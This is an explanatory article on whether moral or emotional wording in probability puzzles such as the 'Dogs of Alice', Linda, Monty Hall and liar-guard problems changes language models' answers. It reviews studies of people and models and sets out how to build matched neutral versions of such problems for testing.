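# Whether moral or emotional wording changes how language models answer probability problems

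## The question, and the "bad dog" problem that raises it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answers a question by generating text that depends on the question's wording. Usually that is what the user wants. In a probability problem, however, the quantities determine the answer, whether the story around them is cheerful or grim. If a model solves a problem about a customer but fails the same problem about a thief, it has made a mistake that anyone can check.

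*Framing* here means wording that a writer can change without changing the quantities or the correct answer. Whether moral or emotional framing changes models' answers to probability problems is still largely an open question. No published experiment appears to have changed only a moral word in such a problem and compared the results. The existing evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from problems with no moral content or from studies of people rather than models.

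### The Dogs of Alice

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), three probability researchers at the University of Florence, gave commercial language models a batch of problems on which intuition tends to mislead people. One of these problems, "The Dogs of Alice", raises the question most sharply.

In the "bad dog" problem, Alice is kind and cheerful, and has always loved dogs and looking after them. Four of her dogs are at a training centre, where they behave so well that they have given the staff no trouble. Ulisse is a white Labrador who is always in good spirits. Minosse is a very large, well-groomed wolfdog. Teseo, also a wolfdog, is beautiful and playful. The problem gives only the name of the fourth dog, Hercules. The solver then has to choose whether Hercules is more likely to be "a bad dog" or "bad but well-groomed".

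The keyed answer is "a bad dog". A reader who has just read about three handsome, well-kept animals can easily picture Hercules the same way, and "bad but well-groomed" seems to suit the household better than "bad" alone. It is still the wrong choice, because every bad but well-groomed dog is also a bad dog, so the longer description cannot be more probable.

The reason is the *conjunction rule*: the probability that A and B are both true is never greater than the probability that A is true. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Some invented numbers make it concrete. Suppose the chance that a dog like Hercules is bad is 0.05, and suppose that 80% of bad dogs in such a household are well groomed. Then:

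- P(bad) = 0.05
- P(bad and well-groomed) = P(bad) × P(well-groomed, given bad) = 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04

Out of a thousand such dogs, fifty are bad. Forty of those are well groomed and ten are scruffy. A bet on "bad" wins in all fifty cases, while a bet on "bad but well-groomed" wins in forty.

Better grooming narrows the gap between the two probabilities but can't reverse it. If 99% of bad dogs were well-groomed, the second figure would rise to 0.0495, still below 0.05. The difference is always P(bad) × (1 − P(well-groomed, given bad)), which can't be negative because neither factor can be. The solver therefore doesn't need numbers or an opinion about what makes a dog bad, and the same argument holds for any property in place of "bad".

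The *conjunction fallacy* is judging "A and B" to be more probable than "A" alone. Long before language models existed, psychologists knew that people readily commit it.

### Linda the bank teller

"The Dogs of Alice" has the same structure as one of the most famous problems in psychology. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply as a student about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option. Half of the students saw the options in reverse order, which made no difference.

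Tversky and Kahneman argue that people replace the question about probability with an easier one about resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist but not like a bank teller, so adding feminism makes the statement match her description better, even though fewer women fit it. When the researchers asked other students to rank the statements by how closely Linda resembled the typical member of each group, their ranking was almost the same as the ranking by probability, with a correlation of 0.98.

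The effect comes from combining a description, a trait that the description makes unlikely, and a second trait that fits it well. "Bad" corresponds to "bank teller", and "well-groomed" to "feminist".

| Ingredient | Linda | Hercules |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A politically active philosophy graduate | One of four well-behaved dogs with a kind owner |
| Unlikely trait | Bank teller | Bad |
| Fitting trait | Active feminist | Well-groomed |
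| Correct choice | Bank teller | Bad dog |

The description of Linda causes the error. When Tversky and Kahneman cut it down to "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the conjunction rule. Alvarez Colmenares (2023), in *What's the Problem, Linda?*, goes further and argues that the effect depends on a stereotyped portrait of a woman. The problem includes no information about what bank tellers or feminists are like, so participants have to supply it themselves. Something similar must be true of the Hercules problem, since its text gives no facts about how often kind people own bad dogs.

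The two problems differ in two ways. Linda's description is about her directly, but readers have to infer what Hercules is like from his owner and companions. Also, nothing in Linda's history rules out a job in a bank, while "well-behaved" nearly contradicts "bad", and this second difference affects the answer key.

Does the moral word contribute to the error? Tversky and Kahneman's other experiments show that people also make it on problems with no moral content. In one, practising physicians ranked the likely symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lung, including an unlikely symptom, partial paralysis, and a fitting one, shortness of breath. Across five such clinical problems, they violated the conjunction rule 91% of the time on average. In another experiment, students bet on sequences of colours from a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those playing for real money,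 65% chose a sequence that was a shorter option with an extra green in front, and therefore less probable than the shorter one.

Some of Tversky and Kahneman's problems did involve wrongdoing. One described a policeman as prone to violence. Subjects thought it more likely that he was in the heroin trade and had recently assaulted a suspect than that he was in the heroin trade alone. Unlike the unflattering word in the Hercules problem, the shocking detail here fits the description. Another problem told students that a convicted smuggler was under investigation. One group gave "He killed one of his employees" an average rank of 3.17, while a second group gave "he killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" a rank of 2.90, closer to the top of the list. But Tversky and Kahneman did not pair these stories with neutral versions, so they can't show whether the crimes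 made the errors more common.

A later experiment comes closer to testing the effect of one word. Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the Linda problem with students in California and found much lower error rates, 58% among those who answered alone without a reward and 33% among those offered four dollars for a correct answer. In separate sessions, they deleted the word "single" from Linda's description. The error rate fell by some 22 percentage points to 36% without a reward, and to 28% with one. "Single" is hardly a moral term, but it has no bearing on the arithmetic either, so it is at least reasonable to suspect that a word like "bad" could matter too.

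People who choose the conjunction may also be reasoning correctly from a different reading of the options. Charness and colleagues quote the economist Colin Camerer, who suggested that when "Linda is a bank teller" stands next to "bank teller and feminist", readers may take it to mean that she is a bank teller and *not* a feminist. The two options then no longer overlap, and the conjunction rule doesn't apply. For Hercules, with the numbers above, the comparison becomes "bad and scruffy" at 0.01 against "bad but well-groomed" at 0.04, and the supposedly fallacious choice is correct. Tversky and Kahneman had considered this possibility and asked a new group to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gives people less reason to contrast the two. In that group, 82% still rated the conjunction higher. This is evidence against the charitable reading as a full explanation for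 human errors, but it isn't evidence of how a language model interprets "a bad dog".

### Moral labels, emotional tone and bad outcomes

People who ask whether "moral or emotional wording" affects a model may mean different things, and a result about one may not apply to another.

A *moral label* is a word that judges a character or an act, such as "bad", "kind" or "thief". The dog problem contains two of them. "Kind" describes Alice, and a writer could delete it without changing the question. "Bad" is part of the event whose probability the solver has to judge. In "Theft at the Greenhouse", another puzzle by the same authors, the answer doesn't depend on a moral label. A man takes two plants from a stock of 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and a witness sees that one of the two is a petunia. Whether the man is a thief or a paying customer, the chance that both are petunias is one half, because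 50 of the 100 other plants are petunias.

*Emotional rewriting* means restating a whole problem in an emotional tone without changing its numbers or question. For example, Alice might write in tears the night before the centre decides whether to keep her dogs, and beg for help with the calculation. This version doesn't need to describe anyone as good or bad.

The outcome itself can also be good or bad, even when the problem describes it in neutral language. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than a thousand people. They asked another group about an earthquake in California that causes such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood together, another conjunction error. The wording is neutral and nobody is to blame, but the event is a catastrophe. The experiment did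 not test for *desirability bias*, in which people or models judge an event less likely *because* it is bad, or more likely because it is good.

In the Hercules problem, "bad" is a moral label, and a bad dog is also an unwelcome outcome for the kind woman who owns him. If the word changes a model's answer, either feature might be responsible.

Psychologists often use "framing effect" more narrowly, to mean that choices change when the same consequences are presented as gains or as losses. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested that effect on Jev, an AI system that chooses among listed options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. Jev's choices barely changed. In the original scenario, it picked the safe option 100% of the time under gains and 97% under losses, while human subjects had gone from 72% to 22%. But the probabilities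 Jev returned shifted a great deal. The loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by about 34 percentage points in the original scenario and lowered it by about 11 in a rewritten one. Gains and losses are not moral labels, but this reversal is a good reason not to trust any wording effect found in only one scenario.

### How researchers put a problem to a model

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. This is called *sampling*.

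A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score by the temperature T before converting it, so a token's probability is proportional to exp(score / T). If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, then at a temperature of 1 the first has a 73% chance of being drawn and the second 27%. At a temperature of 0.5 the chances are 88% and 12%, and as the temperature approaches zero the first token is drawn almost every time.

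The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question. Someone who tries the dog puzzle once and gets "bad but well-groomed" has learned that the model *can* make the error, but would need repeated runs to learn how often it does.

Models can also produce a *chain of thought*, which is reasoning written out before the final answer. Many commercial models have a mode that switches this on. It could plausibly help on a conjunction problem, since a model that first writes "every bad, well-groomed dog is a bad dog" then only has to conclude that a dog is at least as likely to be bad as to be both bad and well-groomed.

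A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with agreed answers, and a model's score is normally the share it gets right. Because the score is an average, a model can get 0.59 by solving each problem about 59% of the time, or by always solving 59% of the problems and never solving the rest.

### What Avena and colleagues measured

The dog puzzle belongs to a set of 20 counterintuitive problems. Avena and colleagues wrote some of these themselves and took others from the literature on paradoxes and cognitive biases, which they reworded so that models would be less likely to recognise them. For comparison, they used 50 standard exercises from an Italian university probability textbook.

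The researchers tested models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek, each with its reasoning mode on and off, for a total of 16 configurations. Each configuration answered every problem in four separate runs at temperature 1, so a model that got the dog puzzle right in three runs would score 0.75 on it. The researchers marked the counterintuitive problems by hand. For the textbook exercises, they had a Gemini model compare the answers with the solutions and then reviewed the marking.

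The mean score was 0.96 on the textbook exercises and 0.59 on the counterintuitive ones. Nine of the 16 configurations scored above 0.99 on the textbook set. The best score on the counterintuitive set was 0.84, from ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning on. Reasoning mode made little difference on the textbook exercises but generally raised scores considerably on the counterintuitive ones. Mistral Large 3 was the only model that did not benefit from it.

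The large gap between 0.96 and 0.59 doesn't measure the effect of wording, because the two sets contain different problems with different mathematics. Several of the counterintuitive problems, such as finding a seemingly infinite waiting time for a bus that may be on strike or analyzing a race between two coin patterns, take some work even for a solver who isn't misled by intuition.

A second comparison comes closer to testing the effect of wording. Avena and colleagues compared models' performance on well-known paradoxes and on disguised versions, which they made by breaking each problem down into its logical parts and rebuilding it inside another story. Nearly all the scores on the familiar versions were close to perfect, except on Simpson's paradox. Performance on the disguised versions was more than 20% lower on average. Avena and colleagues call this *token bias*, a change in a model's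 accuracy caused by familiar or unfamiliar surface wording when the logical structure is the same. They add that the disguise sometimes failed because the stronger models still named the original problem, so the figure is rough.

Their other tests, which use misleading hints and an altered version of the Monty Hall game-show problem, concern why models make errors. They conclude from all their results that models are not yet genuine reasoners.

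In the disguise experiment, a new story changes the characters, setting, length and order of the facts, along with any moral words. The fall of 20% shows that surface wording affects these models' answers, but we can't tell how much of the fall, if any, is due to a word like "bad".

Imperatrice and colleagues later tested the conjunction rule itself and found that surface wording can have erratic effects. They gave Jev an original and an edited version of a Linda-type problem. In both, Jev had to judge whether a person was more likely to have a certain occupation or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly in all 500 responses and the edited version wrongly in all 500, with an average confidence of about 95% in the wrong answer. The researchers then wrote 30 more scenarios, which differed in subject, wording, grammar, language and the plausibility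 of the added trait. Jev was wrong in 54% of 15,000 responses. Eleven scenarios produced only correct answers and nine only wrong ones. In two of the 30, accuracy switched between 0% and 100% depending on which option came first.

Jev is a specialised system that produces no written reasoning, so these numbers are weak evidence about ChatGPT with its reasoning mode on. They do show that two conjunction problems that look interchangeable to a human reader can fall at opposite ends of the scale, with no moral word to account for the difference.

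### What the dog problem leaves open

The text of Avena and colleagues' study reports averages over whole sets and gives no separate score for "The Dogs of Alice", and readers can't work one out from the averages. A mean of 0.59 over 20 problems is equivalent to 11.8 problems solved. The other 19 problems would average about 0.57 if every configuration had solved the dog puzzle in every run and about 0.62 if none ever had, and both averages are plausible. The puzzle's two-option format adds to the uncertainty, because a model that guessed at random would be right half the time.

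Even an exact score would not show the effect of the moral label, because the study reports no version of the problem without the word "bad". If a model failed every time, the conjunction structure alone might explain it, as it did with the physicians and their list of symptoms. The model might also have read "a bad dog" as "a bad, unkempt dog", or it might have solved the familiar Linda problem from memory and been unable to solve an unfamiliar one. Or the moral label might indeed have caused the failure, if the model avoided calling a kind woman's dog bad. A success would be equally hard to interpret, because the model might do better or worse without the word. To separate these possibilities, a tester needs a *matched neutral version*, which is the same problem with the moral wording replaced by neutral wording of similar length and plausibility.

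In their answer key, Avena and colleagues point out that the bad, well-groomed dogs are a subset of the bad dogs, and conclude that the first probability is strictly smaller than the second. But the conjunction rule establishes only that the first probability is no greater than the second, so the two could be equal. The first is strictly smaller only if there is some chance that Hercules is bad and *not* well groomed.

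Readers can easily take the story to leave no such chance. All four of Alice's dogs, Hercules included, have caused no trouble because they are so well behaved. If a well-behaved dog cannot be a bad one, then P(bad) and P(bad and well-groomed) are both zero. The two probabilities can also be equal because of the grooming. The paper's solution uses "well cared for" where the question has "well-groomed", and a dog that belongs to someone like Alice is well cared for almost by definition. If that is certain, the two probabilities are equal even when Hercules might be bad.

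For another puzzle in the set, in which one of two guards is lying about ten coin tosses, the answer key lists two correct answers: "equivalent" and "the second guard". For Hercules it lists only "a bad dog". Some models might instead dispute or decline the question, for example by answering "nothing suggests he is a bad dog". Such an answer, which can be called *premise rejection*, is a fair comment on the story but does not make the comparison. A model that replied "equally likely" because all four dogs are well behaved would have made the comparison and reached a defensible result, but its answer would still be wrong according to the key.

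## Checking whether the moral word changes the mathematics

Suppose a model gives one answer when a coin belongs to a stranger and another when it belongs to a known cheat. Both answers may well be right, because cheats are more likely than strangers to carry trick coins, and a solver should account for that evidence. A tester therefore has to work out whether the moral word changes the correct answer before running any model.

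Let "facts" stand for the numbers and rules stated in the problem, "label" for the moral word, and "answer" for the event whose probability the solver has to find. The word is mere framing only if

P(answer | facts, label) = P(answer | facts)

where the vertical bar means "given". Someone who already knows the facts must learn nothing more about the event from the label. When the label is part of the event itself, like "bad" in "The Dogs of Alice", another adjective may change both probabilities, and the tester has to check that the correct choice between them stays the same.

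Psychologists who study framing in people face a similar requirement. People rate a medical treatment more highly when they read that it has an "85% survival rate" than when they read that it has a "15% mortality rate", although the two descriptions are logically equivalent. Many researchers count this as irrational, but McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that logically equivalent descriptions can still give a listener different information. Speakers tend to mention whatever has increased, so a doctor who talks about survival may be hinting that more patients survive than usual. Before calling a framing effect irrational, McKenzie and colleagues require *information equivalence*, which Sher and McKenzie (2006) define as the case where a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice of wording.

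Moral labels need even more care because "cheat" and "stranger" aren't logically equivalent, so swapping them changes a fact in the story. The tester has to show that this change doesn't affect the correct answer.

### The cheat's coin

A coin that is either fair or two-headed lands heads five times in a row. A two-headed coin always produces this result, while a fair coin does so with probability (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. The five heads therefore multiply the odds that the coin is two-headed by 32, whatever those odds were at the start.

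Say that a stranger's coin has a 1% chance of being two-headed and a known cheat's coin has a 50% chance. These figures are invented, but the calculation works the same way with others:

- For the stranger, the odds go from 1:99 to 32:99, and the probability is 32/131, about 24%.
- For the cheat, the odds go from 1:1 to 32:1, and the probability is 32/33, about 97%.

The chance of heads on the next toss differs too. It is about 62% for the stranger's coin and 98% for the cheat's.

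If the problem gives no starting probability, the solver has to guess one and can sensibly base the guess on the word "cheat". If the problem instead states that one coin in a hundred in a drawer is two-headed, and that the man took his coin from the drawer at random, the answer is 24% whether he is called a cheat or a saint. Whether a moral word is relevant depends on the problem, so a tester can't classify words from a list without reading the problems they appear in.

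A puzzle in *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) shows how to keep a character's honesty out of the calculation. A game-show host throws 10,000 coins on a table and announces that 9,999 are fair and one always lands heads. He picks nine at random, tosses each ten times, and gets only heads. Given those results, the chance that the trick coin is among the nine is about 0.48. The puzzle includes an instruction to assume that everything the host says is true, which rules out any suspicion that he brought more than one trick coin. With that instruction, a writer could call him a swindler without changing the answer.

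### Honest, careless and malicious hosts

A moral word can also matter by indicating why someone revealed a fact. The Monty Hall problem is the best-known case where that reason matters. A car is behind one of three doors, and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks Door 1. The host opens Door 3, shows a goat, and lets the contestant switch to Door 2.

The usual answer is that switching wins two times in three. This assumes that the host knows where the car is and must always open one of the other doors to show a goat, then offer the switch. It also assumes that he chooses at random if both other doors hide goats.

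*Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl* (Rosenthal, 2005) gives a rule for this problem and its variants. If several possibilities are equally likely at first, their probabilities after an observation are proportional to how likely each one made that observation. Here the possibilities are the three positions of the car, and the observation is that the host opens Door 3, shows a goat and offers the switch. The middle columns of the table give the chance of that observation for each position.

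| Host | Car behind Door 1 | Car behind Door 2 | Car behind Door 3 | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the usual rules | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Opens one of the other doors at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Offers the switch only if the contestant has picked the car | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The usual host would be twice as likely to open the door he opened if the car were behind Door 2 as if it were behind Door 1, so Door 2 is now twice as likely to have it. A host who opens a door at random, or by accident as in Rosenthal's version, might have revealed the car. Since he didn't, the two closed doors are equally likely to have it. The malicious host offers a switch only to contestants who would lose by accepting, so any contestant who gets the offer can infer that the car is behind the door they first chose.

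The contestant sees the same thing in all three cases. *Behind Monty Hall's Doors* (Tierney, 1991) describes how Monty Hall himself demonstrated the difference to the reporter John Tierney. Under the usual rules, Tierney won four cars in ten rounds of staying with his first door, then eight in ten rounds of switching. Hall then reread the puzzle as the columnist Marilyn vos Savant had published it and noticed that it didn't require him to offer a switch. He began ending the round immediately whenever Tierney picked a goat and offering the switch only when Tierney picked the car. Hall won the next eight rounds. Martin Gardner, who had written about an earlier version of the puzzle in 1959, told Tierney that the puzzle was "not well-formed" unless the host must always open an empty door and offer the switch.

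Adding "malicious" to vos Savant's wording could therefore reverse the best choice. It still wouldn't settle the answer, because a malicious person may not be malicious every time. *The rationality of irrationality in the Monty Hall problem* (2018) treats the host's mood as the probability p that he plays the malicious strategy in a given game. Over many games, including those he ends early, a contestant who always stays wins 1/3 of the time, and one who switches whenever offered the chance wins (1 − p) × 2/3 of the time. Switching is better if p is below one half and worse if it is above, but the word "malicious" doesn't specify p.

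The word "honest" can matter just as much. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, gave 328 undergraduates problems about "a thoroughly honest game-show host". In one version, he announces beforehand that he will open one of the other doors to reveal a goat. Because he is honest, the solver can treat this announcement as a rule. If he were dishonest, the 2/3 chance of winning by switching would no longer follow. In another version, he announces nothing, so the solver can't infer his rule from his honesty. In a third, he says that he will open one of the three doors at random.

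In some problems, Mueser and Granberg also told students that the host wanted the contestant either to win or to lose. His wishes can't affect the chances once his rule is fixed, but they may be a useful clue when the rule is missing. The students' answers fitted this reasoning. Without a stated rule, 30% switched when the host wanted to help and 11% when he wanted to hinder. With a stated rule, his wishes made no substantial difference.

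This is close to a human version of the test that language models need, although a host's wishes are not quite a moral label. The results are only modest evidence of good reasoning, because they are consistent with about 70% of the students sticking to their first door whatever the problem, which is the wrong choice under the usual rules. Each student in this comparison also saw both the helpful and the hostile host, which may have drawn attention to the difference. Still, the design distinguishes people who respond to the host's intentions only when his rule is missing, which is sensible, from people who respond to them even when the rule is fixed, which is an error. A model may do neither and simply recite "switch", as several did when Avena and colleagues gave them an altered puzzle in which staying was better.

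### Liars and what they choose to say

The answer to "Probabilistic Escape", the two-guard puzzle from the same collection, depends on how a liar behaves. Hercules is a prisoner in a tower. Each guard privately tosses a fair coin ten times and reports the results. The first reports ten heads, and the second reports six heads and four tails in a particular order. One of them has lied. The task is to decide which guard is more likely to be the liar, assuming that the liar doesn't want to be found out.

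Any particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1024, so ten heads is no less likely than the exact mixture that the second guard reported. Avena and colleagues conclude that the guards are equally likely to be lying, and accept "Equivalent" as an answer. But this skips a step. If the first guard is the liar, then the second really tossed the mixed sequence, which has a probability of 1/1024, and the first invented ten heads. If the second is the liar, then the first really tossed ten heads, which also has a probability of 1/1024, and the second invented the mixture. The two factors of 1/1024 cancel. If neither guard was more likely to lie at the start, this leaves

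P(first lied) : P(second lied) = P(a liar reports ten heads) : P(a liar reports this mixture)

The ratio depends only on what liars report, so the fairness of the coin can't settle the matter. "Equivalent" is correct if a liar picks a false sequence at random. But a liar who wants to be believed will probably avoid ten heads, since most people find it suspicious. If he were 20 times as likely to report this mixture as ten heads, the chance that the second guard lied would be 20/21, or about 95%, so "The second guard" is also acceptable.

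That second answer assumes the liar knows that Hercules may mistakenly think ten heads less likely. The puzzle doesn't state this assumption, but Avena and colleagues add it in their solution. A liar who expected Hercules to anticipate this reasoning could report ten heads as a double bluff, and then the first guard would be the better guess.

If a tester writes that one guard "made a copying mistake" instead of "lied", the change removes the motive as well as the moral content. People who miscopy a list aren't trying to look believable, so the reason for suspecting the second guard disappears. A model that changed its answer from "the second guard" to "equivalent" would be responding to a real difference between the two problems.

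### The stolen petunias

In the puzzle "Theft at the Greenhouse", a man steals two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids and hides them in a bag. Bob has seen that one of them is a petunia, and the solver has to find the chance that both are. What Bob saw seems minor but affects the answer, while the fact that the plants were stolen does not.

The random choice is what makes the theft irrelevant. Without it, a solver could reasonably suppose that a thief would take whichever plants sell for more. With it, all 101 × 100 = 10,100 ways to take a first plant and then a second are equally likely:

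- 51 × 50 = 2,550 ways give two petunias.
- 2 × 51 × 50 = 5,100 ways give one petunia and one orchid.
- 50 × 49 = 2,450 ways give two orchids.

Suppose Bob saw one of the two plants, and was equally likely to see either. If the man took two petunias, Bob must have seen a petunia, so all 2,550 of those cases remain. If the man took one of each, Bob would have seen the petunia only half the time, so 2,550 of the 5,100 mixed cases remain. The chance of two petunias is 2,550/(2,550 + 2,550), which is 1/2.

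Suppose instead that Bob asked whether the bag held at least one petunia and received a truthful "yes". All of the mixed cases remain, because the answer would have been "yes" in each. The chance is now 2,550/(2,550 + 5,100), or 1/3.

Both results are special cases of one formula. If r is the chance that Bob learns of a petunia when the man has taken one of each flower, the probability of two petunias is 1/(1 + 2r). A random glimpse makes r equal to 1/2, and the truthful answer makes it 1. Even the word "saw" doesn't fully determine r. If petunias stuck out of the bag and orchids didn't, Bob would notice the petunia in every mixed pair, and the probability would again be 1/3.

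Avena and colleagues answer 1/2 and warn against confusing knowledge about one specific plant with knowledge that at least one is a petunia. Mathematicians have argued over this distinction for decades, usually in puzzles about the sexes of two children. Bar-Hillel and Falk (1982), in *Some teasers concerning conditional probabilities*, argue that a solver has to represent both the information and how it was obtained. *Variations on the two-child problem* (2023) traces the usual answers to a tacit assumption about how the information was obtained. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in the blog post *Hype about conditional probability puzzles*, objects to trick questions of this kind because they hide some of the most important parts of the problem.

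A tester who adds moral wording to a problem can change r by accident. Suppose Bob sees nothing and the man tells him, "One of them is a petunia." A customer making conversation might be equally likely to mention either plant, so r is 1/2 and the answer is 1/2. A thief who thinks stealing an orchid is the more serious offence might admit to a petunia whenever he has one, so r is 1 and the answer is 1/3. The plants and the spoken sentence are the same in both stories, but calling the man a thief changes what Bob can infer from the sentence.

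### Classifying the word before the test

A tester can check each problem in four steps:

1. Solve the problem without the moral word, using only the stated numbers and rules. Note any probability or rule that has to be guessed.
2. Put the word back. Ask whether it could affect a starting probability, the way people or objects were selected, or somebody's decision to reveal a fact.
3. If it could, look for a statement in the problem that fixes that quantity.
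4. Solve the problem again and compare the answers.

The result puts the word into one of three classes.

| Class | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | The stated facts fix the answer, which is the same with and without the word | A cheat draws a coin at random from a drawer with known contents |
| Informative | The word changes the answer by an amount that the solver can calculate | The problem gives separate rates of two-headed coins for cheats and strangers |
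| Ambiguous | The word could change the answer, but the solver has to guess how much | A malicious host follows an unstated rule |

Irrelevant words can be used to test framing, and informative words are useful as a control. In the control, the two versions of a problem have different correct answers, so a model that gives the same answer to both must have at least one wrong.

The tester has to repair or drop ambiguous problems, because they can make good reasoning look like bias. Suppose a test has 20 pairs of problems, and four resemble the problem of the malicious host whose rule isn't stated. A model that reasoned perfectly might change its answer in all four, and the tester would wrongly report that moral wording had biased 20% of its answers. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the same four pairs would produce the same error. A weaker model that ignored the story and recited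 a memorised answer would appear unbiased.

The answer key to the guards puzzle accepts two of the three possible answers, so a model could switch from "Equivalent" to "The second guard" whenever the wording changed without changing its score. A model that guessed at random would be marked correct two times out of three.

Most repairs take one sentence, which has to appear in both versions. The tester can state how many of the coins are two-headed, that the host must always show a goat and offer the switch, or that Bob was equally likely to glimpse either plant. For the guards, stating that the liar chose his false report at random from all possible sequences would be enough, though this replaces the assumption that he wants to avoid detection. If careful solvers still disagree about the answer after a repair, the tester should leave the problem out.

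## Writing matched versions of a problem

After showing that a moral word doesn't affect the correct answer, a tester still needs to write a second version of the problem for comparison, changing the moral word and as little else as possible. "The Dogs of Alice" is a convenient example because the conjunction rule guarantees that the longer option is never more probable, whatever adjective replaces "bad", though keeping everything else constant takes more work.

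### Repairs before any word changes

The published problem needs three repairs:

1. All four dogs have behaved well at the training centre. This nearly contradicts "bad" but has no bearing on a word like "deaf", so the tester should delete it.
2. The longer option is "bad but well-groomed". "But" marks a contrast, which is natural after "bad" and odd after "good". "And" works with any adjective.
3. A solver can reasonably argue that the two options are equally likely. Adding "Hercules may have any combination of these traits" leaves some chance that he is bad and unkempt, which makes "a bad dog" strictly more probable.

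Repairing a published problem creates a new problem, so the tester should also run the published wording. If a model fails the published version but always solves the repaired one, the repairs probably removed the source of the difficulty, and swapping adjectives in the repaired version won't reveal what it was.

### Sixteen prompts

The tester writes four versions of the repaired problem, using "bad", "good", "deaf" and a meaningless code such as "b321". Deafness is unlikely in any given dog, but calling a dog deaf doesn't criticize it. The word appears in both options, so the code version offers "a b321 dog" and "a b321 and well-groomed dog", with a note that b321 is a property a dog may or may not have.

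Each version comes with either a warm or a plain description. The warm one keeps the kind owner and her cheerful, handsome dogs. The plain one is about as long but gives no hint of character or grooming. In it, Alice lives near the centre, Minosse arrived in March and Teseo is four years old. The table shows the eight combinations. The tester runs each combination twice, once with the shorter option first and once with it second, which makes sixteen prompts.

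| Word in both options | After the warm description | After the plain description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | A criticism that clashes with the description | A criticism with little to clash with |
| Good | Praise that suits the description | Praise with little to support it |
| Deaf | An unlikely trait that implies no criticism | The same trait without the flattering company |
| b321 | No meaning, though "well-groomed" still suits the description | Close to the bare logical structure |

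Each comparison changes one ingredient and keeps the others fixed.

| Comparison | What it isolates | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| "Bad" and "deaf" | The moral judgement | One trait seems less likely than the other |
| "Bad" and "good" | Criticism as opposed to praise | Only "good" suits the warm description |
| "Deaf" and b321 | Whether the trait has a meaning | The model handles codes poorly |
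| Warm and plain | The influence of the description | One description is longer or more detailed |
| Shorter option first and second | The position of the correct answer | Any other change in wording |

The comparison of "bad" with "deaf" matters most, and the tester should make it after both descriptions. If "bad" causes more errors than "deaf" only after the warm description, the likely cause is the clash between the word and the story. If it causes more errors after both, the word itself is the more likely cause. Even then, the model can't be choosing the longer option to avoid calling Hercules bad, because both options call him bad. At most, it is choosing that option because the added compliment softens the criticism.

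Answer order also needs to be controlled. Imperatrice and colleagues gave the decision model Jev 30 extra scenarios, and its accuracy averaged 40% when the longer option came first and 52% when it came second. If the longer option came first in the "bad" version and second in the "deaf" version, a tester could mistake this difference for an effect of moral wording.

The list of options must also stay the same. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports that every option added to a question shifted Jev's odds between the correct answer and its strongest rival by more than the usual variation between runs, and that a paraphrase of an existing option took probability away from the original. A tester who wants to offer "equally likely" as a third answer should therefore offer it in all sixteen prompts. The answer format should also stay the same, because Avena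 and colleagues found that models did worse on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice versions.

### When the replacement also changes the fit

The main mistake to avoid is replacing "bad" with an ordinary word and crediting any improvement to the missing moral judgement. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model chooses the longer option 60% of the time with "bad" and 30% of the time with "young". Alice's household is quite likely to have a young dog, so "a young dog" already sounds plausible and gains little from "well-groomed". The replacement has therefore removed both the criticism and the unlikely trait on which the conjunction fallacy depends. If "deaf", which is unlikely but not a criticism, gave 58%, most of the apparent moral effect would be due to how poorly the trait fits the household.

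"Good" has the same weakness after the warm description. One remedy is to write an opposite version of the story, with a neglectful owner and scruffy, bad-tempered dogs, and to offer "good" against "good and scruffy", so that "good" is now the unlikely trait. If the errors occur with "bad" in both stories, the moral judgement may be responsible, but if they occur with whichever word clashes with the story, fit is the better explanation.

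Matching the likelihood of "bad" and "deaf" isn't quite enough, because the second trait may be more common among bad dogs than deaf dogs, or the reverse. Suppose "bad" and "deaf" each have a probability of 0.05, and that 80% of bad dogs but 95% of deaf dogs are well groomed. The gap in probability between the shorter and the longer option is then 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01 for "bad" and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for "deaf". A model that estimates each probability with a little random error will reverse the smaller gap more often, for reasons unrelated to morality.

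The tester can ask a group of people to rate how likely Hercules is to have each trait and how well each trait goes with "well-groomed". The ratings for "deaf" may not match those for the other traits, and even if they do, deafness is still a misfortune. Adding a rare trait that is neither a fault nor a misfortune, such as eyes of two different colours, would help to separate the effect of moral criticism from that of bad news in general.

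### Paraphrases and added sentences

Models sometimes change their answers after a seemingly unimportant rewording. The tester therefore needs *neutral paraphrases*, which keep the word "bad" and reword other parts of the problem without changing their meaning. For example, "From the data available, is it more likely that..." could become "Going by this information, which is more probable...". If paraphrases alone change the error rate by ten points, a ten-point difference between "bad" and "deaf" is not evidence of a moral effect. Emotional rewriting needs this control even more, because it changes many words at once.

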